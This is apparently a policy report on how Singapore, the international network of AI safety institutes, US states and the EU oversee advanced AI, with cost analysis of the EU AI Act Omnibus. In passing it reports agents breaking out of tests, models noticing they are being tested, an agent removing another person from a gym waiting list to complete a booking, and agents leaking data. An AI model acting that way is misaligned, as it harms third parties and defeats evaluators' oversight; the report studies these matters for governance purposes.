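New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, contains similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It applies from 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

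These sums are tiny for the largest developers. Neither state has a testing team like the centre's, so both may struggle to judge the documents they can demand. The centre could judge these documents but has no right to demand them. Sharing documents and expertise would help both sides, but the administration is trying to get rid of state AI laws.

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption, but a president cannot override it by executive order. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many of these laws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*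 (2026) reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was seeking pre-emption from Congress. The two states' laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### What a statute would protect

In 2024, congressional committees approved two bills that would have given the centre a basis in law, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither became law. Representative Jay Obernolte is now sponsoring another. The table lists the main changes since 2025 and what a well-written statute could do about them.

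| What changed | Who changed it | What a statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Name and mission | Commerce secretary | List the tasks, so that only Congress can remove one |
| Director | White House | Require technical qualifications and a fixed term |
| Publication | White House officials, according to press reports | Require publication unless a result is classified |
| Reporting line | White House | Name the person the director answers to and require reports to Congress |
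| Leading role in testing | President, by executive order | Give the centre the unclassified tests |

Setting out the centre's tasks in law would have helped it more than protecting its name. The change from CAISI to CAISSI had little practical effect, whereas the changes of June 2025 altered which risks the centre looks for. But a detailed list of tasks becomes outdated. A law written in 2024 might have omitted agents that break out of their tests, so the law should describe the tasks broadly and let the centre add to them.

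A statute would not have prevented all of the damage. It cannot make a president fill a vacancy promptly, and a fixed term protects the director only if the courts are willing to stop a president from dismissing them early. A legal basis alone would also not give the centre a right to see unreleased models. Congress would have to separately require developers to provide access. The Congressional Research Service mentions two related proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act deals with security testing of the most advanced models.

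The duty to publish would probably be the most valuable protection and the easiest to evade. If the law exempted classified results, the White House could give every important test to the NSA, leaving nothing important to publish. Congress could prevent this by requiring the centre to run a minimum set of unclassified tests on every major American model and to publish at least a summary of the results.

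## Working through a university and partners abroad: Singapore and the international network

Singapore keeps its AI testers further from ministers than Britain or the United States does. In May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital industry and media agency, made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the country's AI Safety Institute (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The centre was already researching trust in digital technology, so Singapore got an institute without founding a new organisation or passing a law.

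### How Singapore divides the work

IMDA is the lead agency, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page. It develops policy and deals with foreign institutes, while the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work with IMDA's help. The centre has a S$50 million grant, but this covers all its research on digital trust and predates the institute.

The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, develops testing tools with industry. It had more than 250 corporate members in May 2026, according to the Singapore government's update of its national AI strategy. Its free tool Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming. The foundation also runs a scheme in which independent firms test AI applications for the companies that use them. The scheme had covered only 30 applications from 14 sectors by May, but they were real products, which most institutes rarely test.

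Sector regulators set the rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in 2025, and the health ministry and the Health Sciences Authority updated their guidelines on AI in healthcare in 2026. The Monetary Authority's guidelines are voluntary, and a bank that ignores them does not commit an offence. They still have some force because the authority considers whether a bank follows them when it assesses how risky the bank is.

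Nobody in Singapore has comparable influence over the developer of a general-purpose model, so the country has much the same gap as Britain. The government says it is assessing whether it needs an AI law that applies to all sectors.

The institute is still active and has kept "safety" in its name. In October 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said the institute was building the country's ability to evaluate advanced AI, together with partners abroad and private testers (CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*). That is a modest description of an institute more than two years old. Its own page lists tests of AI agents and models in several languages, and studies of AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependence.

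### What a university can and cannot offer

A university already employs researchers and can bring in colleagues from other departments for a single project. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page, the institute will bring together Singapore's AI safety researchers. Working through a university avoids some of the AI Office's hiring problems, but academics need to publish, and many of the most important test results are confidential.

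A university may also seem more neutral than a ministry. The best evidence for Singapore's neutrality is the list of contributors to its 2026 research agenda, the Singapore Consensus. The list includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean institutes also took part, all in a personal capacity, but nobody from the American centre did.

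But the university was only partly responsible for this. Four of the seven people in the secretariat worked for IMDA, and the other three came from two non-profits. American and Chinese experts probably came because Singapore is on good terms with both countries. A government that put its institute in a university in London or Boston would not get the same effect.

The institute's greatest weakness is access to models. In June 2026 Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed an agreement with the digital ministry on 14 October and promised technical exchanges about evaluating its models. But the company's regional head of policy said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate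 AI models for safety*). Like organisations anywhere, those in Singapore can apply to use the latest released models to test their own cybersecurity.

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. If that investment did not get Singapore early access, a friendly agreement is unlikely to do so. The investment also gives the government a financial interest in a company that its institute may test. Placing the testers in a university gives some protection against this conflict of interest, although the institute's lead agency is still part of the government.

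Moving the institute into a ministry might not solve the access problem, since the British institute is in the Cabinet Office and still had to wait for Anthropic's models in September. But it might help with security. Developers want to know exactly who can reach an unreleased model, and a campus with students and visiting researchers is harder to secure than a government building.

### The Singapore Consensus and the guidance on agents

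The first Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025, where more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research. They sorted the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, was published in July. It added society's ability to cope with failures and misuse to the research priorities, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also calls for research on two problems that make evaluation harder: models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and developers now use AI to check other AI, whose checks people struggle to verify.

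The experts also concluded in their research agenda that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods would achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability. Singapore's institute can improve the methods but cannot require anyone to use them.

Singapore's main guidance on AI agents is IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in 2026. The government calls it the first such framework from any country. It is voluntary and recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access and do, require human approval for riskier actions, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards.

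A companion report to the 2026 Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task, so an agent that books travel should not be able to read the company's payroll. "Traceable identity" means people can find out which agent did something and on whose behalf. According to the report, some principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and the behaviour of several agents working together is still a research problem.

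In October IMDA followed this with a starter kit for testing agents, which the institute helped to develop. The kit checks both whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes a user in Australia who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. It would have passed a test that checked only whether the class was booked.

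This guidance is more useful to a company that deploys an agent than to a government worried about the model inside it. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, but it relies on the developer to tell it whether the model tends to look for ways around them.

### The international network

No institute can test everything, and small ones can test very little alone. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations.

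The European Commission holds the EU's seat in the network through the AI Office. France also has its own seat, while the other 26 member states are represented only through the EU's. A developer that tells the British institute in confidence about a weakness in its model may not want the AI Office, which can fine it, to learn of it through the network. This has probably caused little trouble so far, because the network's published work covers methods rather than unreleased models.

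In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) also reported a "re-focus" on testing methods.

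Neither reason explains why the network dropped "safety" from its name. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word earlier that year, and the US centre's mission had shifted towards security and competition. Most likely, the other members wanted a name the Trump administration could accept. If so, it was a reasonable compromise, since the United States has most of the leading developers and was still listed as a member in 2026.

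The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do. If American developers hire private auditors under the White House accord, this is one of the few documents anyone could use to check the auditors' methods.

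Members also divided some open questions among themselves. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. Canada wrote about what evaluators should publish and argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous material such as test questions on weapons. France advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision. That advice would suit the AI Office's 40-person safety unit.

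Countries outside the network can work with a member directly. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed that the AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice on testing and knowledge of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

Membership in the network does not give a country access to models, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1. A small country can use the network's methods and test questions, but it must still reach its own agreement with each developer or wait until the model is public.

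### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test in late 2024. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and on several languages. Small differences in how they ran the tests changed the results.

Differences in the number of attempts show how this happens. Suppose a model solves a hacking task 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. A laboratory that gives it ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89 per cent, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Both results are correct, but anyone who compared them without knowing the number of attempts would think the second laboratory had tested a much better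 model.

The second exercise tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. A third exercise tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

Some differences between languages come from the test. Translators may make a request sound more or less threatening, and the AI model that often marks the answers may be worse at some languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4 per cent of prompts in both English and Malay. The AI judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe answers in English and 10 per cent in Malay:

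- English: 4 + (0.05 × 96) = 8.8 per cent flagged as unsafe
- Malay: 4 + (0.10 × 96) = 13.6 per cent flagged as unsafe

The testers would report a gap of almost five percentage points that did not exist. They can find such an error only by having people who speak the language read a sample of the answers. Small members contribute most here, because Kenya and Singapore can supply speakers and cultural knowledge that a larger institute would struggle to hire. Singapore has also worked with Canada on how consistently AI judges mark answers in different languages, and with Japan on translating local safety tests.

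Other differences between languages are real. In a 2026 contest organised by Singapore, participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A government should therefore not assume that a model that passed its tests in English is as safe in other languages. This matters for the AI Office because the EU has 24 official languages.

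Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic office and customer service tasks without leaking data. Some agents finished the task correctly but mishandled data in the process. Twelve tasks are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often. An agent that mishandled data in one task out of five would still handle data correctly in all 12 about 7 per cent of the time.

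### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The network has no authority over its members or over companies, and in autumn 2026 several governments proposed stronger oversight. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and convene countries when AI reached certain capability levels.

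The call initially had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Singapore, Canada, Germany and Australia. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards. The original signatories included only five of the international network's ten members, and the United States, Britain and France were absent. China, which is outside the network, was also not an original signatory.

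The call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify which capabilities would count, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material, which is scarce, hard to produce and possible to weigh. Model weights have none of these properties, and anybody who obtains them can copy them. Inspectors could more easily count the chips in large data centres, but they would learn little from that about what a model could do.

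The nuclear agency also relies on the UN Security Council when a country breaks the rules, and the United States and China each have a veto there. These are the two countries that matter most for AI, and an AI agency with the same design could do little against either of them.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a less ambitious body in September. His "technology stability board" would resemble the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, but its members decide whether to put them into law.

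According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release. That is a bigger job than the Financial Stability Board's, which leaves inspecting banks to national supervisors. To test models, the board would need its own evaluators, whom it would probably have to recruit from the national institutes, and access to the models. It would be much easier to set up a board that only compared national rules and published the gaps.

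Uuk reports that Canada discussed the idea with other G7 countries in September, and that a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament later asked EU leaders to support it. On 3 December Solomon said the need had become more urgent, but he did not confirm that the board would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

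### American objections and what could work without Washington

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Stubb had already tried to allow for such opposition. He preferred a UN agency but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). Støre suggested working through the G7 or through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

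The EU hopes for more from Washington now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. The Democrats could hold hearings and change American law, but they cannot take the country into an international body without the president. A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and leaves the detailed rules for later (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to stop development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. A convention may be too slow. Countries adopted the one on climate change in 1992, and its first binding emissions targets came into force only in 2005. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global body that could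 audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

On 9 November the French government announced another call, this time with seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, but that the announcement contained no timetable or penalties. The directory could still be useful, because it would let outsiders see which models nobody had tested.

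The most practical proposal is a smaller one that Wong made on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders from 31 countries. He suggested that interested countries start by piloting a scheme to share reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines and their regulators do (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). Such a scheme needs neither a treaty nor access to unreleased models. It could start without the United States, because a hospital or ministry that an AI agent has attacked can report what happened even if the developer doesn't.

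The countries would first have to agree on how they may use the reports. American pilots report their mistakes partly because the aviation system gives them some protection from punishment. The European Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian call and can also fine developers, so companies will want to know whether a report sent to the pilot scheme could be used in an AI Office investigation.

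## Limiting the burden that a dedicated AI body can add

Companies that hesitate to share incident reports because the AI Office might use them often also complain that Europe regulates AI too heavily and that a dedicated AI body makes this worse.

The best argument for this view is that much of the cost of following a law is the same for a small company as for a large one, so a law meant to restrain large companies could protect them from smaller competitors. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, repeats a 2021 estimate that a company offering a high-risk AI system would pay at most about €10,000 to comply, and that some would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The highest total for one system, about €17,500, would be 3.5 per cent of annual sales for a firm with sales of €500,000, but 0.0035 per cent for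 a firm with sales of €500 million.

Rules also go out of date. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add most of those rules during the negotiations. A body set up to supervise AI has reason to look for more AI to supervise, and companies that dislike the result can invest elsewhere.

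European industry makes this case most often. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* criticises the nearly 40 new technology laws in six years, some of which overlap or clash. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, gave the complaint much more weight in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. Still, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* summarises his position as wanting innovation and regulation to work together.

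American administrations of both parties have objected too. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that President Biden's State Department had warned that the draft Act would favour companies able to afford compliance and might drive jobs and investment elsewhere. The Trump administration went further, and Zenner and Hallensleben's *Don't abandon our values* mentions direct American requests among the reasons the Commission was considering a pause. Within the EU, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in June 2025. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems.

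The argument about investment has the least evidence behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* points out that the Act is unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag in AI, because many of its provisions had not taken effect. Investors also react to rules they expect, so the Act could have discouraged investment before then, but Europe was already behind when the Act was proposed.

### Burden from the rules and burden from the body

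A company's duty to document its hiring software comes from the law, and complying would cost much the same whoever enforced it. A dedicated AI body adds requests for information, inspections, waiting times and sometimes conflicting instructions. It can also reduce costs by explaining what the law means, so that companies don't have to pay lawyers to interpret it.

The British and American institutes come with almost no rules for developers to follow. The only burden they add for a developer is some staff time and voluntary access to its models. By contrast, in the 16 EU countries that had not finished choosing their authorities by November 2026, companies have rules to follow but may not know whom to ask about them.

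When the Commission asked companies about problems with the Act, they complained mostly about not knowing what to do. Among companies that develop AI, 62 cited missing standards, guidance and other compliance tools, and 52 cited uncertainty about which rules would apply to them. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30 per cent reported uncertainty about the Act's scope, while only 8 per cent mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. These firms chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for all European companies, but the order of the complaints was similar in each consultation.

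Much of this burden came from public and standards bodies doing too little. The European standards organisations missed their August 2025 deadline. Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) reports that the Commission then missed its own 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. The Commission had still not adopted the final version in late November, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Cutting the AI Office's staff would probably have made this worse.

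### A simplification that enlarged the AI Office

The Omnibus changed the body and delayed the rules. It moved the start of most duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards or guidance were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards aren't ready.

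The same law gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and the power to inspect companies and impose daily penalties. The European Commission's *Digital package* page presented this wider supervision as a benefit of simplification. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, saw it as an attempt to centralise control. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*, reported that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the Commission's new powers.

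Enlarging a body can still simplify supervision for companies. A developer with a chatbot on sale in every member state now deals with one authority instead of up to 27. Some businesses had asked for this, as had many governments that could not find enough experts. But the developer also faces an authority with more power to disrupt its business. A small firm that builds hiring software on another company's model does not benefit, because its national authority still supervises it.

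The Office is unlikely to burden many companies at once. The Commission expected the change to give it at least 230 AI systems to oversee, plus up to 100 more inside large platforms and hundreds of small ones that platforms use. The Commission asked for 50 extra enforcement staff, so each would oversee six or seven systems, not counting the small ones. Companies are more likely to face slow answers than constant inspection.

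Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes cosmetic and said that Brussels had mainly gained time. This is largely fair for the high-risk rules, most of which will return unchanged, but less so for supervision, where the change is permanent.

### Where the savings estimate comes from

The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The law that the European Union adopted differs from the proposal in ways that affect this total.

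| Change | Calculation | Saving per year | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | 1.65 million companies × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Softened the duty |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Set fixed dates |
| Move supervision of some systems to the AI Office | (117 − 55) staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Kept, with more exceptions |
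| Simplify paperwork for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million | Kept |
| End registration of certain systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 | Simplified registration |

Half to three-quarters of the total comes from the first line, which relies on a figure of €1,000 per company that is little more than a guess. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 replied. Of those who answered the question on training, 36 per cent put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. At €200 per company, the saving would be about €45 million.

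The 34 per cent in the second line is the expected rise in costs if companies have to comply without standards. It comes from the same survey. A fifth of respondents expected a rise of more than 80 per cent, 13.33 per cent expected 50 to 80, and 26.67 per cent expected 20 to 50. The rest gave no figure. Using 80 for the first group and the midpoints for the others gives

(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) ≈ 34

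The Commission therefore seems to have counted the 40 per cent who gave no figure as expecting no rise. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 per cent. The percentages are also consistent with only 15 or 30 companies having answered the question, a very small sample for an estimate of up to €204 million.

The Commission's estimate for small mid-caps, companies slightly too big for the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, appears to contain a mistake. The Commission started with 38,000 such companies and said that 41 per cent use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems, which gives about 520 companies. The published figure of 1,250 is roughly the result of leaving out the 41 per cent. With 520 companies, the saving would be about €1 million.

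Centralised supervision accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. The Commission assumed that without it, ten countries would each need ten specialists and the other 17 would need one each, and that a specialist costs €60,000 a year in every country. If the 55 people in Brussels cost twice as much as their national colleagues, the saving would fall from €3.7 million to about €0.4 million. Some countries would probably never have hired their specialists, which is a better reason to centralise than the saving.

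The permanent savings in the table come to about €6 million a year, excluding those from duties that the final law only softened. Almost all the other savings come from the delay and will stop when it ends. The Commission could not quantify the savings from several other measures, so the true figure may be higher, but €433 million a year is not a sound estimate of what the Omnibus saves.

### Two very different estimates from one study

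In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk rules would cost €100 million to €500 million a year, plus around €100 million for verification. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, or €6.2 billion a year, which is at least ten times the Commission's figure. It also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, describes the think tank as a high-profile American lobbyist.

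Both estimates go back to the same research. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, responded to headlines about Mueller's figures by pointing out that the figures drew on a study it had helped write for the Commission. That study put the extra cost at up to 17 per cent of investment in a high-risk system, for a developer that had none of the required measures in place. Mueller's €31 billion makes sense only if roughly that rate applies to AI investment in general. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. A tenth of Mueller's total, matching the midpoint of that forecast, is €620 million a year, almost exactly the top of the Commission's cost range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI the rules cover.

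The press release for Mueller's report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also says that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. This is close to the CEPS study's highest figure for building a quality management system from scratch (€330,000) plus a year's upkeep (€71,400). A firm that already has such a system would pay far less. The Act requires the AI's provider to have the quality management system, so a firm that only uses the AI would not have to pay for one.

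A third estimate, from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, is €3.3 billion a year. The Parliament Magazine cites it under a headline that uses €31 billion, although €3.3 billion a year comes to €16.5 billion over five years. DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of cybersecurity laws at €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times as much. If these figures are roughly right, a government that wants to cut the cost of digital regulation should start with cybersecurity.

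Journalists have also misquoted the savings:

- The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised up to €5 billion in total by 2029, from changes to data, cybersecurity and AI laws together. Bonini (2025) reported this as €5 billion a year.
- eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* added the €5 billion total to €150 billion a year from digital business wallets, a separate proposal. The Commission's figure for the wallets assumes that every company adopts one.
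- The same article credited simpler documentation with €225 million a year. The Commission had estimated €2.5 million for that and €222.75 million for ending the staff training duty.

### What delay and weak enforcement cost

The Commission estimated how much money the delay would save companies but did not put a monetary value on the protection people would lose. It acknowledged that benefits for fundamental rights would come later and called this proportionate.

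By the Commission's figures, the high-risk rules would cost companies €268 million to €804 million a year if standards were not available. Avoiding all of that for 16 months would save them about €360 million to €1.1 billion, or between 80 cents and €2.40 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. On this rough comparison, which leaves aside indirect costs such as products that companies never launch, the delay is worthwhile only if the rules would have prevented less harm than companies save. A wrongly rejected job application or loan can cost one person thousands of euros, so the rules would not have to prevent many of them to outweigh the savings.

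Some systems may escape the rules for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so the company can keep selling new copies. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. The German Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky warned that companies had an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early.

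Most software changes often, so many of these systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the exemption also gives companies a reason not to redesign flawed products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned. Legislators could have set a similar date for private ones.

Companies also face higher costs when each of the 27 member states interprets the same law in its own way. If a legal opinion on whether a product is high-risk costs €5,000, a firm that needs one for every member state will spend €135,000, far more than the Commission's estimate for complying with the rules. In the Commission's survey, 57 per cent of companies expected difficulties from divided supervision. National practice can diverge widely, as it does in data protection, where the German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024 and the Spanish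 281, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. By preventing such divergence, a central body may save companies more than they spend on answering its requests for information.

By autumn 2026 some of the sharpest criticism of the Commission was that it did too little. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, from Ursula von der Leyen's German party, told Politico that the Commission's working methods did not suit such rapid change and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted. Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen* reports that he also thought the Commission had been wrong to neglect liability, the duty of AI companies to pay for harm they cause. Other members of the European Parliament have proposed new liability provisions. Liability would add little paperwork for careful companies, but it compensates victims only after the harm and only if the company has the money.

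According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article, the newspaper found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that small budgets and staff shortages had hampered enforcement. Voss and the Act's business critics want different things, but both have reason to want the Office to work faster.

### Six ways to limit the burden

**Thresholds** spare small developers the heaviest duties. The Act's threshold for models is based on the computing used to train them, so it will miss some dangerous small models, and it will miss more as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years.

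Thresholds can also depend on the size of the company. The Omnibus gives small mid-caps simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. For most violations, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. But a company with 20 employees can sell hiring software that ranks a million applicants, so the number of people affected would often be a better measure than the number of staff. The lower maximum also doesn't apply to violations of the rules on general-purpose models, where a start-up might need it most.

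**Codes of practice** are quicker to revise than laws, but they protect people less because signing is voluntary and companies help write them. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code more force by approving it through a formal legal act. This eliminates a procedural step but leaves codes voluntary.

One point of contact also simplifies incident reporting. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the relevant national authority. But nobody else can step in if the Office is slow or gives in to political pressure. A law could let a national authority take temporary measures if the Office misses its four-month deadline for answering that authority's request.

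**Sandboxes** let companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each country must have access to at least one by August 2027, a year later than planned, and the AI Office may open its own, giving priority to smaller firms. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, so people affected by a test have less protection than customers of an ordinary product. Supervisors may also become reluctant to criticise a system they helped to develop. The Commission budgeted only three people for the Office's sandbox, so it will help few companies unless the Office takes staff from enforcement.

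**Review dates** give legislators a chance to remove rules that are no longer useful. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. But each review invites lobbying and gives companies a reason to wait. When the August 2026 deadline was postponed by 16 months, companies that had prepared for it had spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that had done nothing gained time. Consumer groups and some standards organisations had warned the Commission that delay would discourage investment in compliance. Finland also argued, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), that any delay to the Omnibus itself would reduce predictability. A review should therefore leave existing duties in force until legislators have agreed on a replacement.

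**Relying on tests done elsewhere** saves companies from proving the same thing twice. Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide where product laws already give enough protection to replace parts of the Act. But an earlier test may have checked for something different. For example, a medical device can be electrically safe and still give worse diagnoses for some patients.

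The AI Office could treat foreign evaluations of models in the same way. If the British institute has already tested a model's hacking ability, the Office could accept the result after seeing the method and repeating a sample of the tasks. This would probably save the Office more time than it saved the developer. But the Office would repeat any mistake of the institute's that it failed to notice, so it should still run its own tests on the most dangerous models.

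## How the four arrangements handled the AI incidents of 2026

In spring 2026 the AI Office did not have Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so it could not have checked the British institute's results for the model. The struggle over access to Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents in July are the best practical test so far of the four arrangements.

### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and supplied it to more than 40 companies and organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it mainly to look for flaws in their own systems. Axios reported two weeks later that the programme did not include CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had only briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do.

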